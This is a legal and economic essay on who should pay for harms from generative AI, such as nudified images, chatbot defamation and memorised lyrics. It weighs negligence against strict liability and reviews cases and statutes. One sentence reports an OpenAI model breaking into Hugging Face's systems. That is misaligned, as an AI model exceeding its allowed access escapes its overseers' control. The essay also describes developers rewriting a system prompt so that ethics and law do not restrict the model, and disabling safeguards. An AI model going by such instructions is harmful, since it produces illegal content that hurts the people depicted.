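That difference can decide whether the service exists. If the deployer earns $5 million a year before these costs, it keeps $4 million under negligence, but under strict liability it loses $1 million and closes. Because the harm and the filter together cost $1 million more than the deployer earns, closing is a loss to society only if the service is worth more than $1 million a year to other people. Most of those people are users, and if they would pay an average of a dollar more per request, the deployer can raise its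 price and stay open. Strict liability therefore closes a worthwhile service only when the deployer can't charge for enough of its value.

Under a pure knowledge standard, the deployer can skip both precautions without liability, since it never knows which 1,000 requests are harmful. It keeps its $5 million, and 1,000 people suffer $50 million of harm. It might still install the filter to protect its reputation, but it would have no legal incentive to.

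### Who can best weigh the costs

To apply Hand's formula, a court has to estimate the probability and cost of an accident and the cost of avoiding it. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed an easier test. The court would ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party, the *cheapest cost avoider*, would pay for the accident whether or not avoiding it was worthwhile.

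Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a medicine that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little good because patients cannot tell whether they are at risk. The manufacturer cannot tell either, but it can look for a safer drug or develop a test that identifies vulnerable patients, so Calabresi and Hirschoff would make it pay. The answer could change if a reliable test came with the medicine and patients had a good substitute.

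The patient's vulnerability is much like an external fact, since nobody can tell it from the prescription. The example therefore answers the common objection to strict liability that the deployer could not have known about this particular woman. The deployer can know roughly how often such requests are harmful, and can pay for better checks or withdraw the feature. The woman's only precaution is to keep every picture of herself off the internet, which is a heavy burden and is beyond her control if a classmate has a camera.

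Calabresi and Hirschoff also discuss bystanders, using the example of a lawnmower manufacturer that warns users not to mow where there are stones. The warning does not stop a stone from hitting a passer-by, and many forbidden uses are predictable. Similarly, a deployer's terms of service tell users not to make pictures of people without their consent, but the person in the picture has probably never read them.

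The test is less useful for deciding where liability should stop, because almost everyone involved is better placed to weigh the costs than the woman in the photograph, including the user, the deployer and a developer that released a model's weights years ago. Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted that courts could easily misapply the idea and that strict liability was never meant to make anyone a general insurer.

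### How much of an activity takes place

Total harm depends on the number of requests as well as the precautions taken with each. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argues that negligence law mostly ignores how much of an activity people do, which he calls the *activity level*. A court can decide whether a driver was careful at a junction, but it has no good way to decide how many miles someone should drive in a year.

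Shavell gives the example of taxi drivers who are all careful, though some still hit pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe nothing for these accidents, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares cover the cost of the accidents, so people take fewer rides.

In his model, a seller takes care *x* with each unit and sells *y* units. A unit costs *c(x)* to produce and causes expected harm *l(x)* to strangers, and customers get a total benefit *b(y)*. The gain to society is

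*b(y) − y·c(x) − y·l(x)*.

Under strict liability, competition brings the price to *c(x) + l(x)*, the seller's cost plus the harm to strangers. Customers stop buying when another unit is worth less to them than that price, which makes society's gain as large as possible. Under negligence, a careful seller charges only *c(x)*, so the price leaves out the harm to strangers and customers buy too much.

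In the invented example, filter A costs $1 per request and the remaining harm averages $5 per request. Suppose a user values a picture at $3 more than the deployer's other costs of making it. Under negligence, the price adds only the $1 filter to those other costs, so the user buys the picture and gains $2, while the request adds $5 of expected harm to other people. Under strict liability, the price would add both the filter and the expected harm, $6 in total, and the user would not buy it.

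The activity level matters most for services with a high rate of abuse. Suppose a "nudify" app with the same costs receives a million requests, of which 950,000 concern people who have not agreed. Hand's formula requires both precautions, and if the app uses them, it owes nothing under a rule based only on care, even though it would still make 9,500 harmful pictures a year and cause $475 million of harm. A court could avoid this result by holding that offering such an app is itself negligent. Shavell expects courts to take the activity level into account when the right level is obvious, and Minnesota's legislature thought the right level was obvious enough to ban nudification.

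Shavell's reasoning also applies to anything else that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as safety research. If research reduced the extra cost of check B from $8 million to $3 million, the deployer under strict liability could spend $3 million to avoid $4.5 million of damages, so the research would be worth paying for. Under negligence, the discovery would make check B part of reasonable care, so the deployer would have to spend $3 million a year that it could previously avoid and would be better off not doing the research. This seems the best economic argument for strict liability for external facts, because a cheap way to check those facts is what companies most lack.

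Strict liability has a drawback when victims can also reduce the harm, because people who recover all their losses have less reason to limit their own risky activities. Shavell proves that in such cases no liability rule based on losses and care gives both sides the right incentives, and the better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. He uses this to explain why the law already applies strict liability to wild animals and very dangerous work, which are distinctive activities whose victims are usually just going about their lives. Making sexual pictures of strangers fits the same description, because having one's photograph online is ordinary. Shavell later argued, in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (2018), that courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. Under that restriction, a generator would be less likely to face strict liability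 as it became more popular.

These results assume that the deployer pays for all the harm it causes, but many victims never sue. In the invented example, strict liability stops making filter A worthwhile if fewer than about one victim in 45 recovers her loss. Minnesota's nudification law allows up to triple damages, which would make up for the missing lawsuits if one victim in three sued. If every victim sued and won triple damages, the deployer would owe $15 million with filter A alone. It would then save money by adding check B, even though the check would cost $8 million and prevent only $4.5 million of harm.

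### Compensation and proof

Under negligence, each of the 100 people in the harmful pictures bears a $50,000 loss because preventing the losses would have cost more than the losses themselves. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that Hand's formula favours those who cause accidents over those who suffer them. The deployer can spread the $5 million total over a million requests, but the people pictured cannot spread their losses and gained nothing from the service.

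Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, defends a similar result without weighing costs. He argues that liability depends on the risks the parties impose on each other and whether the defendant has an excuse. The woman in the photograph poses no comparable risk to the deployer. The deployer would have to offer its ignorance as an excuse, which is a weak one for a company that chose to run the service without a way to learn the relevant fact.

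Strict liability is also easier to prove. A claimant in negligence must show which precautions were available, what they cost and how many pictures they would have stopped. Most of that evidence is in the deployer's files and concerns a system whose behaviour even its engineers may be unable to explain. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly for lack of such evidence. Under strict liability, a claimant need only prove that the system made the picture, that she was a minor or had not consented, and that the picture harmed her.

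Judges can also misjudge the costs, and under negligence, in this example, safety suffers much more when they are too lenient than when they are too strict. If a court wrongly demands check B, the deployer can ignore the demand and pay $5 million in damages, which is cheaper than spending $8 million, so the error does little damage to safety. Shavell notes that a standard set so high amounts to strict liability. If a court wrongly thinks that filter A is unnecessary, the deployer can drop it, and 900 more people are harmed.

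However, strict liability invites more claims. The example produces 100 valid claims a year under strict liability and none under negligence if the deployer uses filter A. Shavell's model omits the cost of running the courts, and he accepts that more liability could lead to too many disputes.

### What users lose when a deployer refuses

When a deployer refuses a lawful request, it loses only its fee, and the user loses whatever the picture was worth beyond that. The example so far has counted both losses as the deployer's. Suppose instead that the deployer bears only $2 million of check B's $8 million cost, and the other $6 million falls on consenting adults who give up because they do not want to send a passport. Under strict liability the deployer will add the check, since doing so costs it $2 million and avoids $4.5 million of damages, even though the check costs society $8 million and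 prevents only $4.5 million of harm. A court applying negligence could count the users' losses and hold that filter A was enough.

This is a numerical version of the argument in *Smith v. California*, and its strength depends on the kind of content. Few people besides the user benefit from an intimate picture of a real person, while a correct answer about a senator's record also benefits voters who never paid for it. Suppose the million requests are questions about public figures, 1,000 of which would produce a false accusation, and that accurate answers are worth $20 million a year to the public beyond what users pay. With the same costs and damages, strict liability would still close the service, and society would lose $19 million a year. Strict liability is therefore much easier to defend for intimate images than for statements about people, and the U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar conclusion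 when it required fault in libel cases.

### Companies that could not have done better

Strict liability makes a deployer pay even if it has done everything a careful company would do. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, thinks this is unfair to providers of AI systems because strict liability would make people worry about remote dangers in everything they do. The paper proposes that German law make providers liable only for negligence. A provider's duties would normally begin when someone tells it about a specific infringement, though riskier applications might need active monitoring. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses or releases it openly would not have to filter outputs.

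A deployer that cannot check a fact can still stop offering the feature, as Judge Beezer said of film producers who could not establish a performer's age. Damages can also be a cost of a business that the deployer chose to run for profit.

The economic case for strict liability is stronger against companies that handle many requests than against individual users or developers that have already published a model's weights. A developer that published weights two years ago can't recall them, so making it pay now would not stop that model from producing illegal pictures, although the prospect of paying might affect its next release. A user who reasonably but wrongly believed that a woman had agreed to a picture would bear a $50,000 loss on one request, while a company could spread it over a million.

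### Large and small companies

Large companies can predict their losses more accurately than small ones. The deployer in the example expects 100 harmful pictures a year. If they occur independently, its damages will be between about $4 million and $6 million in 95 per cent of years. A start-up with 10,000 requests a year and an equally good filter expects one harmful picture a year. It would owe nothing in about 37 per cent of years, but at least $150,000, three times the average, in 8 per cent of years. Insurance can even out these losses if an insurer understands the risk well enough to price it.

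Building a filter costs about the same however many requests it handles, so the cost favours large companies under both rules. Strict liability adds uncertainty about damages, which a small company may be unable to bear even if its managers are careful.

Strict liability gives very poor companies too little reason to take care. Owners with only $20,000 to lose will not spend $300,000 on a filter for their app, however large the damages, because bankruptcy is cheaper. Strict liability may therefore leave the market to the largest firms and the least responsible ones. Negligence has the same weakness against companies that cannot pay, and requiring insurance would help under either rule.

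### Economic models of generative AI

In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel applies the economics of accidents to chatbots and considers, among other factors, whether the victim could also have prevented the harm. A researcher who receives invented academic sources from ChatGPT can check whether they exist, though this takes effort and perhaps expertise. A man whom a chatbot falsely accuses in someone else's conversation has no chance to check the output, nor does a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads. Because such victims cannot protect themselves, the argument for strict liability is stronger for most external facts than for errors that mislead only the user.

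Sarel criticised European proposals that would in effect have imposed strict liability for "high-risk" AI systems and a fault rule for the rest, because this division doesn't match the relevant economic considerations. The EU has since withdrawn the AI liability directive, which contained the fault rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective software, including AI, but, according to Feng, it covers death, personal injury, damaged property and lost data, not infringements of copyright or of the right of personality. A woman humiliated by a generated picture would probably need a medically recognised psychological injury to claim under it.

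De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare holding the developer liable with holding the user liable. In their model, a user such as an architect chooses between a safe option that earns nothing and a risky one that earns money but, in bad conditions, does more harm to strangers than it earns. The user cannot see the conditions but can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability *p* the system's information is reliable and its recommendation correct. Otherwise the recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. For example, a system that is reliable 80 per cent of the time is right 90 per cent of the time. The user can pay to check the system's information, which sometimes exposes a fault. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but users cannot see how much it spends.

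If the user is liable, the user has the right incentives to check and choose well, but the developer has no reason to improve the system, because buyers won't pay more for accuracy they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the user may stop checking because somebody else will pay. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is better only when the user's checks are critical. They also find that a better starting technology can make matters worse, because users stop checking while it is still worthwhile.

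Whoever is liable in the model normally pays without proof of fault, so the model mainly compares who pays rather than strict liability with negligence. In one variant, users escape liability if they have made the check. This resembles a negligence rule, but a court would need evidence that they had done so. The developer's hidden investment also matters to the choice of standard, because a negligence claimant would have to prove that the investment was too low.

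The model does not fit many of the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images, because it assumes users who do not know whether they will cause harm and, if anything, would prefer not to. A user who knows that a woman has refused does not have that uncertainty, and checking the AI's information would not change what he does.

### Copyright and *GEMA v. OpenAI*

Copyright already has a rule close to strict liability. In the United States, someone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright even if they thought they had permission. That belief usually affects only the amount of damages. Section 230 is not a defense, because it does not affect intellectual property law.

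The leading European case on AI output is *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers in Germany, sued because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). If a simple prompt produces the lyrics, a court may infer that the model has memorised them, and memorisation counts as reproduction. The ruling concerns nine songs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

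According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the prompts. The judges reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed, built and operated the system, while the prompts only triggered the output. They accepted that lyrics are hard to remove from a trained model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements, for example with filters. Before the judgment, Feng had argued that providers do not actively generate the output and resemble websites that host other people's posts.

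The responsibility is only partly strict. As with defamation, a German court can order an infringer to stop without proof of fault, but damages require intent or negligence. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the artists' personality rights by attributing distorted lyrics to them, according to MME (2026), a Swiss law firm.

OpenAI appealed the judgment in December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. On 31 July 2026 the Regional Court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company that generates music, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, but *KI-Urteil* (2026) notes that the ruling can be appealed and that the question of payment is not finally settled.

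Copyright shows that AI companies can operate under a demanding rule about output, but it is an easier case than intimate images. OpenAI selected its training data, so it could have found out whether the lyrics were in it. It could also have sought a licence from GEMA, which represents very many songwriters. No organisation can license the faces of people in uploaded photographs, and nobody can license sexual pictures of a child. Strict liability in copyright therefore encourages companies to buy permission, while for intimate images it mainly encourages them to refuse requests.

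A company may also gain from accepting liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers whom rights holders sue over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to spending more on avoiding infringement.

### Damages and punishment

The economic arguments for strict liability concern who should pay, and they do not justify convicting someone without fault. Calabresi and Hirschoff distinguish damages, which leave a company free to carry on and pay, from criminal prohibitions, which people are expected to obey and which carry a stigma. They think prohibitions suit conduct that society is fairly sure does more harm than good. Where society is less sure, they would make the best-placed party pay and let it decide whether to continue.

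In the invented example, the deployer takes every precaution that is worth its cost and still makes 100 harmful pictures a year. Under strict civil liability, the deployer pays $5 million, and if the service is valuable enough, it raises its prices and stays open. If each picture also made its managers guilty of a crime, raising prices would not keep them out of prison. They would have to close the service even if it were worth $100 million a year to the public, although no legislature had decided to ban it.

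The other arguments for strict civil liability do not justify strict criminal liability either. A prison sentence does not compensate the woman in the picture. Difficulty finding evidence inside an opaque system is a reason to ease an injured claimant's burden of proof, but a prosecutor who cannot prove guilt should lose. The state also does not need strict criminal liability to reduce a harmful activity, because it can ban the activity itself. The operator of a banned nudification app can know that it is breaking the law without knowing anything about the people in the photographs.

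Civil penalties can have much the same effect as a criminal ban when they far exceed the harm. At Minnesota's maximum of $500,000 for each unlawful use, the 100 remaining pictures would cost the deployer $50 million, ten times the harm they did. Penalties that large make sense for a feature the legislature wants to eliminate. If they applied to general image services or chatbots that answer questions about real people, they would drive out services whose benefits exceed their harm.

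## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

The deployer in the invented example trained and ran its own model, so there was only one company to charge. Often one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third puts it in an app, and the user may be careless or lying. Lawyers disagree about which of them should pay and what a claimant should have to prove.

### Software without intentions

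In *Bouck* and the Google libel cases, much depended on what the company knew, but software has no knowledge or intentions in the ordinary human sense. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that a company should not face an easier legal standard because it replaced a human worker with an AI system.

Their rule is based on the liability standard that would apply to a human. If a human would face negligence or strict liability, so does the company that uses the AI. If a claimant would have to prove that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the company must instead have taken reasonable care in designing, training and using the system. A knowledge standard therefore becomes a negligence standard. In the invented request, a court would ask whether a careful operator would have relied on the typed sentence "she is 22 and agrees",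 and would not have to decide what the software knew.

Ayres and Balkin reason that knowledge standards protect human freedom because people who fear liability keep quiet, a concern that does not apply to software. They also consider readers' interest in what an AI system writes, but reply that the law does not excuse a deliberate libel just because readers might enjoy it. That reply misses Justice Brennan's point in *Smith v. California* that readers would lose lawful books if sellers became too cautious. A chatbot's maker may likewise fear liability, and can stop the chatbot from discussing a senator's real misconduct. To adopt their view for statements about public figures, courts would also have to decide that *New York Times v. Sullivan* does not protect generated statements.

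*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding, case by case, whether a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

The online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model be liable for its actions as if they had done them personally, under criminal as well as civil law. If a crime required intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent. The post was written after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

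Several readers objected that the post applied a civil rule to criminal law. A farmer whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land owes for the damage but is not guilty of trespassing. A man whose dog bites someone may owe the medical bills, but the law does not treat him as if he had bitten the victim. The author answered that criminal liability was the aim, that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog, and that convicted companies would mostly pay fines. The critics' argument seems stronger. If companies would only pay money, civil damages would have the same effect and also compensate the victim, while criminal liability would put the few individuals who run models themselves at risk of prison.

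The proposal is also less strict than its title suggests. A human artist given the same photograph and typed sentence would not have known that the woman had refused, so he would have lacked the knowledge the crime requires. Treating the AI system as a person would therefore leave the deployer innocent too. So when the missing fact is external, it makes little difference whether software has a mind. Ayres and Balkin's rule avoids this problem because it depends on the company's precautions.

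### Careful engineers and safer products

Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts should examine the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Choi thinks blaming the product lets engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. A court could hold engineers to reasonable care, meaning what they ought to do, or to customary care, which the law expects of doctors. A doctor who follows a recognised school of practice meets the customary standard even if most doctors disagree with that school. Choi suggests the customary standard may suit AI better while methods are changing quickly.

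A standard based on industry custom would sometimes favour the claimant. The South Carolina woman suing xAI alleges that other image companies already filtered their training data and screened requests. If she is right, xAI fell below the custom. The standard would not help a claimant who complains that no company in the industry checks for consent.

The kind of injury is a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. As Choi explains, American negligence law mainly compensates bodily injury and damage to property. Defamation is an exception, but courts often reject claims for emotional distress alone, which is usually the only harm to a woman shown in a generated picture. A court might agree that the deployer was careless and still award her nothing. A statute that gives her a right to sue, as Minnesota's nudification law does, removes that obstacle whatever standard of fault it adopts.

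Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, would hold the companies that make deepfake tools liable under the law on defective products. They argue that these companies can pay and are best placed to change the tools, whereas victims usually cannot identify the user, most users could not pay anyway, and Section 230 protects the platforms that host the pictures. A tool would be defective if it lacked basic safeguards against the easy, anonymous and untraceable creation of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people.

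A tool that refuses to sexualise any identifiable person would meet this test, and one that keeps track of its users would at least help the victim identify someone to sue. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would also let victims claim the company's profits, which would help when the harm of humiliation is hard to value in money. They are more certain than the courts have been that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. They doubt that product liability can apply to political deepfakes, because the Constitution protects political speech, but they expect the same safeguards to reduce political deepfakes indirectly.

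### Careless users and lying users

In *Whodunit?*, the law student Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who does not suspect that AI tools make things up and publishes a scandalous falsehood that one invented. Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" for such users, who would be liable only if they had thought of the possibility of harm and ignored it. The company that put the model on the market would be liable instead.

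The shield would not protect users with technical knowledge of AI, users who had already seen the same model do something similar, or users who chose a tool plainly designed to be dangerous, such as a pornography generator. Ayres and Balkin would treat the blogger more strictly. They think a reasonable person should know that chatbots invent accusations and should take reasonable steps to check one before publishing it. They accept that this duty could relax if such errors became rare.

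Pearson defends the shield because ordinary people do not understand how AI works. That is a fair reason to excuse someone whom a chatbot misled, but it has little to do with consent. A man who asks for a nude picture of a colleague does not need to understand neural networks to know whether she agreed. The shield therefore suits false statements much better than intimate images.

Pearson also notes that a company could defeat the shield by requiring every new user to take a tutorial on the model's faults, since the user would then count as informed. This would give companies a reason to teach users, but it could also shift liability back to users who had only spent a few minutes clicking through the tutorial.

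Lies cause a more serious problem. Pearson would not hold companies liable for malicious use, and compares them to gun manufacturers. In the hypothetical request, the company would therefore pay if the user carelessly but honestly believed that the woman had agreed, but not if he lied about her agreement, even though the deployer received the same statement in both cases. After a lie, she could recover only from the user, and she may not know who he is.

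A better rule would make the effect of a user's lie on a company's liability depend on how predictable the lie was. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated even hijackers as a foreseeable danger, and Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. A company can easily foresee that a user will type a false assurance of consent, but it has a much better excuse if it is deceived by a skilled forgery that passes a serious identity check, because that is harder to foresee.

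The table compares the proposals for the case in which the user lied about the woman's consent.

| Proposal | Who pays | Standard | After a lie about consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Each company according to its role, and users who publish | Usually reasonable care | The company pays if it should have expected the lie |
| Choi | The employer of careless builders, or the builders themselves as professionals | Reasonable or customary care | The company may pay, but a court may not compensate distress alone |
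| Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues | The maker of the tool | Defective design | The maker pays if the tool lacked basic safeguards |
| Pearson | The company that marketed the model, in place of careless users | The user's negligence, which passes to the company | Only the user pays |
| The forum post | Whoever runs the model | No fault, unless the offence requires intent | The deployer pays for civil harm |

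### Deployers who remove safeguards

The developers of Alien Chat, a Chinese AI companion app, connected it to an overseas language model and rewrote the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before any user message. According to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a Shanghai court found that the new instructions allowed explicit sexual content and stated that morality, ethics and law need not restrict the model. The court treated these instructions as clear evidence of intent. The developers reviewed only the characters' background stories, not the conversations.

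The app had about 116,000 registered users and took in more than 3.6 million yuan, roughly $520,000. Examiners reviewed 12,495 sections of chat from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 sections, or 29 per cent, as obscene. The obscene sections came from 141 of the 150 users. In September 2025 the court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

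The Alien Chat prosecution did not depend on an external fact, because China bans obscene material even for adults. Prosecutors proved state of mind from what people at the company had written about what they wanted the model to do, whereas Starbuck has to find somebody at Google who knew about a particular false statement. That evidence shows what kind of content a deployer intended, but it would not show that the deployer knew a particular woman had refused or a particular user was 15.

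On appeal, the defence argued that the instructions were meant to make the conversations livelier and that the foreign model tended to produce explicit replies anyway, and it asked for expert tests. An expert could run the model with and without the rewritten instructions and compare how often each version produced obscene text. If the rates were similar, the instructions would still show what the developers wanted but would be weak evidence that they caused the output.

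Shanghai's First Intermediate People's Court ruled on 3 December, after hearings in January and May 2026. It changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material but left both sentences unchanged, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The judgment is final because Chinese criminal cases normally allow only one appeal.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, had questioned punishing developers as helpers when the users were not charged. A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, answered a similar argument in 2026. Six developers had disabled a model's safeguards and sold a service that made about 376,000 pictures for $24,000. The developers argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court held that users acted only within a framework that the developers had built, so the developers were the producers.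 It gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) quotes one of the judges as saying that sentences should take into account how easily AI inflates the number of pictures.

In a copyright case in November 2025, another Shanghai court held the user liable and cleared the AI platform, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The platform had a complaints system and terms protecting copyright, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. The companies' conduct seems to explain the different results better than the users' conduct does.

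However, a deployer who chooses a model that already produces illegal material does not need to write instructions asking for it, and so leaves less evidence. A court should therefore also consider why the deployer picked that model and what the deployer did after seeing the output.

### Product liability statutes

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to ComplexDiscovery, the bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue a developer for a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. States could keep stronger protections. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

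Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. That would cover the developers of Alien Chat, who deployed someone else's model. It does not seem to cover a deployer that leaves a model unchanged and never asks its users' ages. The claim would then be against the developer, although only the deployer deals with the users.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

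Under the Directive, a woman shown in an AI-generated picture could probably claim only for medically recognised psychological harm, such as post-traumatic stress disorder. The preamble states that invasions of privacy, discrimination and purely financial losses do not create liability by themselves, so she could not claim for a lost job alone. If a chatbot falsely accused a man of a crime, he could not claim for the damage to his reputation.

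Statements raise another difficulty because, under the preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because the Directive expressly covers software, but a court could still decide that the harm came from the information rather than the software. The Directive fits a claim like Garcia's, over a child's death, much better than a claim about a picture or an accusation.

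When the Directive does apply, the company owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's act, such as a user's lie, combined with a defect to cause the damage. The company can try to recover some of that amount from the third party.

### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight* developer, which publishes its model for anyone to download, never sees users' requests, so it cannot check consent, ask a user's age or act on a complaint about a picture. The forum post proposes holding the person who runs such a model fully responsible, even a private individual at home. One commenter pointed out that this would do little about a dangerous model, since other people could keep running it.

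The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product remains liable for it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

Choi thinks a developer has a stronger defence if someone else retrains the model and it then behaves very differently. But the defence weakens if such retraining is common. A developer that releases an image model knows that some users will try to remove its refusals, just as a deployer knows that some users will lie.

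The developer controls the model before release. It can keep sexual pictures out of the training data and test how easily a stranger can undo the safeguards. Leaving out the pictures probably works for longer than training the model to refuse, because a user who wants the missing ability has to collect pictures and train the model on them. A court could ask whether the release was careful, given what developers knew at the time. German lawyers who studied image generators reached a similar rule, based on the state of the art at the time of download.

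Strict liability would work badly for models that are free to download. It improves on negligence partly by raising a service's price to cover the harm, but a free download has no price to raise. Suppose 200,000 people download a model, and one in 1,000 of them makes ten harmful pictures, each causing $50,000 of harm, for a total of $100 million. If filtering the training data costs $2 million and prevents 80 per cent of that harm, negligence law would require the developer to filter. Under strict liability the developer would still owe $20 million after filtering, with no income from the downloads, so it would probably not release the model. That might be the right result for a model that is mainly good at undressing people. For a general model, it would take a free tool away from researchers and small companies whose uses are harmless.

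### How jurors divide the blame

In many American civil trials, a jury divides the fault among the parties by percentage. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people blame the AI system, which cannot pay. They gave each of 199 Americans with university degrees two of four invented cases, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

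Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case, which produced 97 answers with an AI share to reassign. In 71 of these answers (73 per cent), some of that share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it to the deployer. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After the researchers allowed for that, extra blame still moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

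Two participants each began by giving the victim 10 per cent of the fault, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. One then gave the AI system's whole share to the deployer, which raised the deployer's share to 55. The other changed the split to 25 for the victim, 30 for the deployer and 45 for the user. If the victim lost $100,000, the user had no money and each defendant paid only its own share, the victim would receive $55,000 under the first participant's split and $30,000 under the second's.

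Nguyen and colleagues propose *joint and several liability* for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect everything the defendants owe her from any one of them, which would be $90,000 under the first split and $75,000 under the second. The rule protects her if the user cannot pay, but she still loses the share of damages that matches the fault jurors shifted onto her.

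Jurors might distort their findings if they knew that assigning a company a small percentage of the fault could make it pay for everything. The researchers tested this by explaining such rules to some participants, who then divided the fault a third time. Averaged over four of these threshold rules, the share of findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). The estimates for individual rules ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 points, and none was statistically significant. Few participants seem to have adjusted their findings to reach a particular payment, though a sample this small could miss a moderate effect for any one rule.

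The experiment is only indirect evidence for cases about external facts. No scenario involved an intimate picture or a defamatory statement, and the participants decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Jurors would probably assign little blame to a woman whose clothed photograph a stranger altered. They might blame the user heavily because he lied, which would reduce the deployer's share.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on dividing liability, a party that carelessly fails to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. If a jury assigned 80 per cent of the fault to the user who lied and 20 per cent to a careless deployer, the deployer would owe the woman her whole loss. Judges do not have to follow the *Restatement*, and states differ. But the rule makes sense here because the user's lie is what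 the deployer should have guarded against.

### Contracts that pass on the cost

Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer mostly to contract, and Pearson expects companies to sign indemnities, which are promises to repay another party's losses. The woman in the picture has not signed any of these agreements, but an indemnity leaves her no worse off as long as she can still sue a company with money. It can also shift the cost to whichever company can prevent the harm more cheaply.

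A large developer may make small deployers promise to cover all liability, but a start-up with $20,000 in the bank cannot keep such a promise. If the victim can sue only the start-up, she bears the loss when it goes bankrupt. If she can also sue a careless developer, the developer bears the risk that the promise is worthless, so it has a reason to check its customers' safeguards and insurance before selling to them. This seems a good reason to let her sue both companies and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

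Some laws limit what contracts can do. Under the EU Directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault, but only in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

Companies also write indemnities into their user terms, but these, like xAI's suits against its users, are unlikely to raise much money. Contracts between companies can do more to prevent harm. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can require each deployer to verify ages, keep records and refuse requests for sexual pictures of real people, and can cut off any deployer that does not comply. An open-weight developer can put the same conditions in its licence, but it cannot switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.
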